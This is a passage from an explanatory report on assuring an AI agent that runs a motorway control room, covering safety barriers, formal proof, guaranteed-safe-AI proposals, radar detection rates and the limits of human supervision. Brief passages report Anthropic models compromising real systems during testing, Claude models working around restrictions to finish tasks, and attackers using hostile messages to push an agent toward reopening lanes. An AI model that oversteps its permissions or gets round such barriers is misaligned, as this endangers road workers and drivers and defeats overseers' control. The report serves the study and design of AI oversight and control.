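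According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that these models lacked the safeguards in its released products, which would have blocked the behaviour. It has since expanded its monitoring and asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to follow required practices, as described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The point about safeguards is fair, but it means that results from testing a model alone may not hold for the finished product. The motorway operator needs to test the exact combination of model and safeguards it will use. It should also keep the test copy physically disconnected from the live signs, because an agent that has been told the road is simulated may take risks with a real one.

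## Barriers that block dangerous actions, and what can be proved

A safety barrier is a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks dangerous actions whatever the agent decides. Engineers can often prove that a barrier follows its rule in every case, which they can't do for a language model. But a barrier can act only on what its sensors detect. For example, a barrier that keeps a lane closed during a stopped-vehicle alert will still let the lane reopen if the radar has missed a stopped car.

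### Railway interlocking

Railways have used barriers since the 1850s. In 1855 a signalman at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London gave a driver the signal for the Brighton line, but the points, the movable rails that steer a train, were still set for Croydon. The driver got back to the right line without serious consequences. John Saxby spent a year on a device to prevent such mistakes and patented it in June 1856, according to a 1914 newspaper account held by the National Library of New Zealand. In his design, the position of the points governed the signals.

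In a traditional signal box, a signalman moves points and signals by pulling levers. Horizontal and vertical bars move with the levers and physically stop anyone from setting a conflicting route (Connor, 2022, *London Underground Signalling*). The guide *Mechanical locking* explains that a lever will not start to move unless the levers it depends on are already in the right position. Its first movement locks those levers in place, and it frees the levers that may safely move next only when it has travelled its full distance.

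Modern interlockings do the same job electronically. Suppose a dispatcher requests a route into platform 2 while another train has a route out of it over the same points. The interlocking handles each request in five steps, based on the sequence in RailwaySignalling.eu's *Railway interlocking principles*:

1. It checks that no existing route conflicts with the new one and that the track is clear.
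2. It moves the points and locks them.
3. It waits for detectors to confirm that the points have moved.
4. It clears the signal.
5. It keeps the points locked until the train has passed.

This request fails at the first step, and the signal stays red. The same would happen if the dispatcher were tired, malicious or a language model, so the interlocking's designers don't need to understand how the dispatcher makes decisions.

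These barriers need reliable sensors. Before a train crash in Washington in June 2009, the signalling system had wrongly shown the track ahead as clear, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). An interlocking with perfect logic can still let a train into an occupied section if a detector reports the section as empty.

### The traffic-signal conflict monitor

At an American road junction, a controller usually decides when the lights change, and a separate conflict monitor checks the signals it produces. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it can catch faults in the wiring as well as in the controller. A technician programs the monitor with a list of the traffic movements that may have a green light together, often by making connections on a small circuit card.

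If two conflicting greens appear for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and switches the lights to flashing red in every direction, or to flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. The lights normally keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor.

An interlocking blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, whereas a conflict monitor reacts after a conflict has appeared. Reacting afterwards is usually good enough at a junction, because most drivers take longer than half a second to move off. On a motorway, drivers may start to move into a lane as soon as its Red X disappears, so a barrier there should block the command before it reaches the sign.

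The monitor also has no information about traffic. The controller could hold an ambulance at a red light for an hour without triggering the monitor, because no conflicting signals would be green at the same time.

### A complex controller with a simple fallback

Lui Sha described a more general version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple, verifiable fallback controller, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the system as long as the fallback could still take over safely. This kind of design is also called runtime assurance.

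Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if necessary.

The fallback must take over early enough to stop the drone before the boundary. Suppose the drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, and the fallback needs half a second to take control and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone travels 10 metres before it starts to brake. Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 20²/(2 × 4), which is another 50 metres. The switch must act at least 60 metres from the boundary, or 62 metres if it checks the position only ten times a second, because the drone can travel 2 metres between checks.

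Engineers can prove that the drone will stop in time whatever command the AI sends. At every check, either the drone has enough room to fly on until the next check and still stop, or a fallback system takes over and stops it. The proof assumes that the position reading is correct, the brakes work and the wind is no stronger than expected.

Driverless metros rely on a similar calculation. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes onboard software that works out a train's braking curve from the slope of the track and triggers the emergency brake if the train is going too fast.

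For the control-room agent, the fallback might keep every existing Red X in place, set a new one for each alert and call an operator. This is less safe than the drone's fallback, because the queue keeps growing while a lane stays closed, whereas a drone can hover inside its geofence until someone takes over.

A barrier is also much harder to verify if it needs AI to perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task to avoid this, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of having it share the road. On the motorway, the operator could require the officer at the scene to press a button on a handheld device once everyone is clear of the lane. Simple software can check for a button press without interpreting an image, though the officer could press it too soon.

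### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property. It needs a model of the system, a precise statement of the property, and a proof that every state the model can reach has that property.

For example, an interlocking might control two conflicting routes, A and B. The property to prove is that they are never set at the same time. Neither is set at the start, and the model lists the commands the interlocking accepts in each state.

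| Current state | Accepted command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither route set | Set A | A set |
| Neither route set | Set B | B set |
| A set | Release A | Neither route set |
| B set | Release B | Neither route set |

No sequence of commands can leave both routes set at the same time, so the property holds. In the model, the dispatcher may send any command at any time, so the proof does not depend on how the dispatcher behaves. A proof about a barrier can cover a language model in the same way, without describing how the language model works.

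Listing every state becomes impractical in larger systems, because 100 routes, each either set or unset, have about 10³⁰ combinations. Engineers can instead prove that the property is true at the start and that no accepted command can make it false, so it stays true however many commands follow.

Even thousands of successful tests leave some chance of failure. A proof leaves none, as long as the model matches the real system.

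### Paris Métro line 14

The Paris transport operator RATP turned to formal proof after problems with SACEM, a train protection system that went into operation on the RER A suburban line in 1988. Pelhate, the head of RATP's safety software workshop, recalls in the presentation *B : Une méthode de développement de logiciels sûrs* (2001) that the specifications were ambiguous and that no one could be certain the tests were sufficient. Engineers rewrote the specification mathematically and tried to prove that the software met it. They found about 20 design or coding errors, and the system entered service a year late.

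RATP used proof from the beginning on line 14, its first driverless metro line, by applying the B method. Engineers start with an abstract specification, such as a requirement that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They add detail in stages until a program can translate the result into code. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, small theorems that together show that the more detailed version still meets the specification.

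According to Pelhate, the safety software for line 14 came to 115,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada code. Its engineers proved all 27,800 proof obligations. Software can do most of the proving. In a typical onboard system that Lecomte and colleagues describe, software proved 83 per cent of the 23,000 obligations, and the remaining 3,900 or so needed human help. That system also had 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that were not critical to safety.

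Line 14 opened in October 1998. Lecomte and colleagues reported in 2020 that no bugs had been found in the proved software, in tests or in service, since the proof was finished. They work for ClearSy, which develops the main B tool, so they have an interest in the method's success. Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, also reports that the software was still at version 1.0 and had caused no problems. The software's successor carried its first passengers in February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*, so the original had run for a little over 25 years.

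The service record would be fairly weak evidence without the proof. If all 19 original trains had run for 20 hours a day until early 2021, they would have completed about 3.1 million train-hours. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper limit of about one fault per million train-hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed by SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. The proof is the main reason to believe the software was reliable enough for SIL 4, and the record gives some reassurance that the specification was right.

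The proof did not cover the whole metro. Pelhate notes that the method did not deal with real-time behaviour or the underlying system software. Lecomte and colleagues add that software can't meet SIL 4 by itself, because engineers must also consider how the hardware running it might fail.

Proved software can still receive the wrong data, as Leuschel points out. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, reports that the software for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico was formally proved, but that the proof relied on assumptions about the track layout, which engineers had to check separately. People used to do such checks by hand, and Lecomte and colleagues say that comparing 100,000 items of railway data with 1,000 rules usually took more than six months. Once engineers have written the rules mathematically, a computer makes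 the comparison in minutes.

A motorway barrier would need similar checks. ORR found that National Highways had incomplete and inconsistent records of its roadside equipment, which made it harder to connect new signs to existing systems. If the records linked a radar unit to the wrong sign, even a barrier that had been proved correct could check one lane and allow another to reopen.

### Guaranteed safe AI

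The engineers of line 14 designed their software so that they could prove properties of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get mathematical guarantees for systems that include AI, even if nobody understands the AI. The method would combine a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would check whether the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

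For the control-room agent, the world model would describe how signs, vehicles and drivers respond to the agent's commands. The specification might require that the agent have less than a one in 10 million chance of reopening a lane with a stopped vehicle in it. The verifier would either prove that the agent meets this limit or put an upper bound on the chance that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this level of confidence, and compare AI to bridges. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but it is less clear that theory can do as much for a motorway, because drivers are far less predictable than steel.

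The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 100,000 for each of the agent's 200,000 interventions a year, the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification for a whole year is about 14 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the chance of error would have to be below one in 3.9 million per intervention, and the operator would need evidence that it was.

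Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This set is difficult to choose on a motorway. If it includes ignoring a Red X at 70 mph, no closure can guarantee an officer's safety, but if it does not, the guarantee will not cover a drunk driver who does this.

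Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be a good reply for the most extreme risks, but it doesn't help the motorway operator, because an agent can kill someone by misreading one camera image. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it gives reviewers something specific to challenge. But a trial on a real road can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a model.

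Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround the AI with simpler guards. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to make the symbols match it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule was toxic without data about human cells.

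The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, tried to put the proposal into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). One grant of £460,000 funded research on frontier AI in simulated self-driving cars, according to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025).

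The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer made sense. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is much easier to model than a road because everything it handles is already data.

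In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The plan puts cybersecurity first and lists transport signalling and airspace management among possible applications. For physical systems, it describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, much as in Simplex. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in 2027 and has postponed work on guarantees for transport, though none of this shows that such guarantees are impossible.

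Proofs are becoming easier to produce. By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple points out that requiring a proof also makes it harder for the AI to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test.

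People still have to choose what to prove. An AI could prove that no lane reopens while both the radar and the camera report a vehicle, and the checker would accept the proof. But this property is too weak, because it lets a lane reopen when only one of them reports a vehicle. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

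### One rule for the control room

Suppose the motorway operator adopts the rule "no lane reopens while a stopped-vehicle alert is active". A barrier between the agent and the signs would check every command to remove a Red X and block it if the lane has an active alert. The barrier needs only a small program, which engineers could model and prove correct. In the agent's safety case, the proof would support only the narrow claim that the agent's commands cannot reopen a lane while it has an active alert.

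The first attempt at a proof would probably fail. Suppose the barrier finds no alert and passes the command, but the sign takes two seconds to change. If an alert arrives after one second, the Red X disappears while the alert is active. Verification software can find this sequence automatically. The engineers could make the sign check for alerts at the moment it switches, and add a second rule that the barrier must restore the Red X if an alert arrives later.

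They must also decide what happens if the radar loses its connection. A simple barrier would receive no alerts and let every lane reopen. A safer one would treat a lost connection as an active alert, following the principle in *Mechanical locking* that a signalling system never assumes equipment has worked correctly.

The agent must have no other route to the signs, such as a maintenance page that accepts the same command. Claude models have worked around restrictions when they could not finish a task as instructed, and an agent that found such a page could break the rule even if the barrier worked correctly.

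Response time is unlikely to be a problem. In a 2017 demonstration at Hitchin, north of London, a formal B model controlled real trains and responded to each event in between 0.03 and 0.14 seconds, according to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026).

### What the radar misses

With these changes, the rule could hold perfectly even with a car stopped in an open lane, because the barrier responds only to alerts. Its value therefore depends on how well the radar detects stopped vehicles.

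National Highways tests the radar by reviewing 24 hours of camera footage from each stretch of motorway that has it. Staff check whether the radar produced an alert for each vehicle that stopped, and whether each alert matches a stopped vehicle. The tests take place afterwards, so they don't affect how operators respond.

ORR reports that in 2025 the footage showed 926 stops, of which the radar detected 786 (85 per cent) and missed 140. The average alert time of 16.2 seconds covers only the detected stops. The radar produced an alert within 20 seconds for 88 per cent of detected stops, which is about 690, or 75 per cent of all stops. In about a quarter of all stops, the barrier would therefore still have had no alert to act on 20 seconds after the vehicle stopped.

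These tests count only stops that are visible on camera, and each lasts a single day, which may not include fog or heavy snow. Results for individual stretches are imprecise. On the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 stops, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 56 and 90 per cent. ORR recommended that National Highways consider larger samples and more frequent tests, and the company is investigating whether software that analyses video could allow tests longer than 24 hours. The radar must cover at least 95 per cent of these motorways, but growing vegetation can reduce its coverage.

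Cameras can catch some of the vehicles that the radar misses. In the invented safety case, the agent checks a lane 20,000 times a year before reopening it, and a vehicle is still there in 100 of those checks. If the agent tried to reopen the lane every time and only the radar barrier could stop it, it would reopen a lane with a vehicle in it about 15 times a year without breaking the rule. With only the camera check, which misses one vehicle in 500, it would do so once every five years. With both, it would do so once every 33 years.

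The last figure assumes that the radar and the camera fail independently. This is partly plausible, since radar works in the dark, but both could have difficulty detecting a motorcycle lying on its side. A barrier that used the same camera image as the agent would add little protection if that image froze.

Cameras can also show debris or a person on foot, which a system for detecting stopped vehicles may not report. A patrol officer can look behind a recovery truck, notice spilt fuel and confirm that everyone has left the lane. But a patrol takes time to arrive, and the officer is then exposed to traffic too.

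The operator could require all three: no radar alert, a clear camera image and an officer's report. This would prevent more dangerous reopenings but also keep more empty lanes closed. If each condition wrongly blocked 2 per cent of reopenings, independently of the others, the barrier would delay about 1,200 of the 20,000 reopenings a year.

### Harms a barrier can and cannot exclude

A barrier works best when the harm requires a particular command in a situation that the barrier's sensors can reliably detect. Conflicting train routes meet both conditions. The lane rule meets the first, so it gives good protection against hostile messages. An attacker may persuade the agent to reopen a lane, but the barrier will still block the command while an alert is active. The operator could reasonably promise that the agent will not reopen a lane during an active alert, but not that there will be no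 collisions.

A barrier that only blocks commands can't prevent harm from an omission, such as the agent ignoring an alert and leaving a lane open. The operator could have the barrier set a Red X automatically for every alert, but about 5 per cent of radar alerts in the 2025 tests did not match a stopped vehicle. If each detected stop produced one alert, this would cause about 40 needless closures a day across the network. The barrier also wouldn't protect the 140 vehicles that the radar missed.

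The agent might also cause harm through a sequence of permitted actions. If it may dismiss alerts that it considers false, it could dismiss a real one and then reopen the lane without breaking the rule, because no alert would be active. The operator could stop the agent from dismissing alerts, but other harmful sequences would remain, such as reassigning an officer and then reopening the lane while the officer is still in it. Formal verification can check sequences of any length, but only if the model includes the relevant facts. It would not detect the danger to the officer if the model recorded the officer's assignment but not the officer's location.

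The rule itself may be wrong, and a proof would not reveal it. Leuschel describes a formal model that was fully proved but turned out to rest on contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. The problem appeared only when software ran the model step by step, a technique called animation. In a separate project, work on a formal model of a new European train control system uncovered more than 50 problems in versions of its specification. The motorway operator could run past incidents through its model and ask traffic officers whether the results made sense.

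An officer might notice, for example, that a faulty radar unit could produce an alert that never ended. The barrier would then keep the lane closed indefinitely, so operators would need a way to override it. Anyone who used the override by mistake could create the hazard the barrier was meant to prevent.

Finally, the supposedly safe state can cause harm. A stopped train is usually safe, which is one reason barriers suit railways so well, but a stopped taxi can delay a fire engine without hitting anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency responders.

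If a false alert causes the motorway barrier to keep an empty carriageway closed, an ambulance may have to take a longer route, and the patient could die even though every component followed its rule. The operator could add an exception for emergency vehicles. But if the agent could use the exception whenever it received a message that an ambulance was coming, an attacker could trigger it by sending a fake message.

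## What human supervision adds

Human supervision protects road users only if the supervisor notices an agent's mistake, understands it, is willing to overrule the agent, and can act in time using a control that works. People are poor at watching for rare mistakes, so a supervisor who carefully checks a few dangerous decisions adds more safety than one who approves every decision.

A person can still catch things that a safety barrier can't, such as an officer on foot whom the radar doesn't report.

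### Five conditions

Suppose the control-room agent wrongly concludes that lane one is clear while an officer is still collecting cones there. The agent's degree of authority determines what the operator needs to prevent an accident.

| Condition | Advising | Acting after approval | Acting alone within limits | Acting alone without fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Check the lane before following the advice | Spot one bad proposal among many | Happen to be watching this incident | Know which of the agent's many actions to watch |
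| Understand | See why the agent thinks the lane is clear | Do the same from a short summary | Work out what the agent has just done | Reconstruct a plan that may span several incidents |
| Have time | Take as long as needed while the lane stays closed | Do the same while other proposals pile up | React within seconds | React within seconds, or after the harm |
| Have a working control | Do nothing | Press "reject" | Restore the Red X and stop the agent removing it again | Cut the agent off from every tool it can reach |
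| Be willing | Ignore a suggestion | Accept a delay and perhaps explain it | Overrule a system that is usually right | Overrule it and take over all its work |

Approval protects the officer well because nothing changes on the road until the operator presses a button. It doesn't help with a missed closure, because if the agent dismisses a radar alert as false, the operator never sees a proposal. Requiring the operator's approval for dismissed alerts too could fix this.

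When the agent acts alone, the operator often has too little time to correct a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly removes a Red X, the first car reaches the sign four seconds later, and the sign takes two seconds to change. The operator then has two seconds to notice the mistake and order the Red X restored.

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe a "Last Time To Decide", the latest moment at which an operator can choose an action in time for it to work. To find it, they subtract the time the action takes from the deadline. If a queue will reach a blind bend in 12 minutes and a patrol needs nine minutes to get there, the operator has three minutes to decide.

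A stop button may also do less than the operator expects. If it halts the agent but leaves every sign unchanged, a lane the agent has just reopened stays open.

The agent's explanations don't necessarily help the operator understand a mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The approval screen should therefore show the camera image and the officer's last report, as well as the agent's summary of them.

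### Why people miss automation's mistakes

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with human supervision. Designers automate a job because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check the computer. If the computer decides faster or uses more information than the person can, the person can't check each decision properly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The person also has to stay alert while almost nothing goes wrong.

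Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) measured how quickly attention fades. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half hour.

People find it harder to catch automation failures when they have other tasks. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while also supervising software that monitored the engines. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people caught 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught 82 per cent. People whose only task was to watch the engines did well in both conditions. A control-room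 operator who also answers telephones is more like the people with three tasks.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to fly a simulated aircraft with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

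Adding a second person doesn't necessarily solve this. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often, but it didn't reduce the number of problems they missed when the aid gave no alert. The EU AI Act's oversight duty also requires that supervisors of high-risk systems be made aware of automation bias, but this research suggests that awareness won't prevent a missed closure.

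Professionals are affected too, not just students in short experiments. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. Reliable software improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when the software missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when working without the software.

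An agent can make a control room safer even if automation bias makes the human operator less attentive. Suppose the operator working alone misses 5 per cent of stopped vehicles. If an agent misses 2 per cent and the less attentive operator catches half of those, the two together miss 1 per cent. The company running the motorway needs to measure how they perform together, since neither the agent's accuracy nor the operator's alertness is enough to predict it.

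### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

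| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
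| 0.2 | Sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control until she takes over | Begins to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had travelled less than four metres since the alert, which came too late for the operator to help. Uber had designed the software to wait before braking hard because the company was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

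The operator had working brakes and steering, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

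Uber had also removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

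The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The operator was watching television at the wheel, which is worse than a lapse of attention, and a single crash can't show how much of her behaviour was due to the automation. But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, despite making few checks, so the problem wasn't limited to her.

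After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds and notifies a supervisor. A control room could monitor its staff in the same way, but cameras would not show whether they had understood the agent's mistake.

### Approving 300 proposals a shift

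In a hypothetical example, an operator on a 12-hour shift approves 300 of the agent's proposals, and one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. That is an average of 0.3 dangerous proposals a shift, or about one every three shifts. About 74 per cent of shifts (0.999^300) contain none.

Spending two minutes on each proposal would take ten of the 12 hours. If the operator also has to answer calls and talk to patrols, each check will probably be much shorter.

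Dangerous proposals are harder for a human supervisor to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30 per cent when only one scan in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

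When targets are even rarer, people can miss most of them. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed data from a mobile phone game about airport security. Players found about 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only about 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent.

An operator who missed 30 per cent of dangerous proposals would approve one about every 11 shifts, or more than once a week with two shifts a day. At a miss rate of 73 per cent, it would happen about every five shifts. These rates come from baggage screening and could be higher or lower for traffic proposals, but the motorway operator can't assume that human approval will stop nearly every dangerous one.

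When dangerous proposals are rare, the operator can also become less willing to object. Suppose an operator reviews about 300 proposals in a shift, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, and catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the safe ones. An average shift then has 0.21 correct rejections and three mistaken ones, so only about one rejection in 15 is right. If managers then complain about delays, the operator will soon learn to approve proposals that seem doubtful.

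Asking the operator for approval less often would help. The control room reopens about 20,000 lanes a year, or 27 a shift. If every dangerous proposal is to reopen a lane, and the operator reviews only reopenings, about one in 90 of the proposals reviewed is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Checking each for two minutes takes less than an hour per shift.

The motorway operator could also plant fake dangerous proposals, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Its staff would then see dangerous proposals more often, and it could measure how many they caught. If they caught all 300 planted proposals, the 3/n rule would support a claim that they miss no more than about 1 per cent, as long as the fakes were as hard to spot as real ones. Software would have to stop an approved fake from reaching the signs.

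### Three views of the agent's role

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies from five countries, advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks. They want a person to approve any high-impact action, and they want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) also advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

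*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cyber security agency CISA and eight partners, covers equipment that controls physical systems, including traffic. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and recommends limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved. An operator who spends five seconds approving an agent's proposal to reopen a closed route is formally involved, but the agent has in effect made the safety decision.

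The agencies' caution is reasonable while attacks on agents still succeed and methods for testing them are immature. But a rule based only on the agent's risk leaves out the risk of not using it. Network operators argue, with good reason, that control-room staff are already overloaded and that software can respond faster. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff from rail, power-grid and air-traffic operators, report that control-room staff carry a substantial mental load and want AI to reduce it.

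Acting quickly can also prevent harm. Suppose a car stops in a lane that carries ten vehicles a minute, and an overloaded operator takes three minutes to set a Red X. If an agent set it in 20 seconds, about 27 fewer drivers would approach the stopped car in an open lane. Waiting for approval could remove much of that benefit, which is another reason to require approval only for reopening lanes.

Mussi and colleagues propose that operators and AI check each other's plans. In the control room, an operator might decide to reopen a lane that looks empty on camera, and the agent could flag that an officer is still assigned to the incident. They argue that passive supervisors quickly lose vigilance, and would rather make the person a "director" who sets goals and gives instructions to one or more agents.

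This design is attractive because it also catches human mistakes. However, each side may check less carefully because the other is also checking, and both may rely on the same frozen camera image. Mussi and colleagues present proposals rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that real examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited.

A simulator trial could compare the three approaches. Experienced operators would handle the same incidents with an agent that does only low-risk tasks such as drafting messages, with an agent that closes lanes alone, and with an arrangement where the agent and operators check each other's decisions. The tests would include busy nights, hostile messages, and planted errors by both the agent and the operators.

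The agencies' advice would gain support if operators often approved planted errors, or if attackers often got dangerous commands past them. The network operators' argument would gain support if the agent helped get a Red X displayed sooner without causing more dangerous reopenings or needless closures. Mutual checking would have to catch more errors, including the operators' own, than the other arrangements without delaying urgent closures too much.

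### When the agent is switched off

People lose skills they don't use, and Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer be experienced at running it. The first supervisors of a new system learned the job by doing it, but their successors may never have done so. Better automation gives people less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

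Suppose 20 operators share the control room's 50,000 incidents a year, or 2,500 each. If the agent takes over 99 per cent of them, each operator handles 25 a year, about one a fortnight. These will probably be the incidents that are too difficult for the agent, so operators will face the hardest cases with far less practice than they get now.

Thinking skills may fade faster than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Control-room work consists mostly of tasks like these.

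Medicine provides some evidence that using AI may weaken people's unaided skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

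Operators need these skills most when the agent stops suddenly, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a failed update. At 50,000 incidents a year lasting half an hour each, about three are open at any moment, and more in a storm. The operator must find out which lanes are closed, where the officers are and what the agent was about to do. If this takes two minutes per incident, the operator needs six minutes to catch up. Leaving every Red X in place protects the closed lanes, but not a car that breaks down in an open lane during those six minutes.

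CISA recommends that infrastructure operators keep a way to return to manual control or conventional automation, and train staff to check AI outputs against other sources. The control room could run one shift in ten without the agent, so that each operator handles about 250 incidents a year without it. Those shifts would also show how well people perform on their own, but drivers would go without the agent's faster closures.

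Practice in running the motorway without the agent also makes operators more willing to intervene. An operator who suspects that the agent is misreading a camera may still leave the agent on if they doubt that the staff could manage without it.

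## Assurance after deployment

Assurance has to continue for as long as an AI agent is in use, because the agent, its tools and the roads all keep changing. An operator can widen the agent's authority in stages, watch for warning signs that are more common than injuries, and cut the authority back when something specific goes wrong. In November 2026, for example, a regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they drove into roadworks, although they had hurt nobody there.

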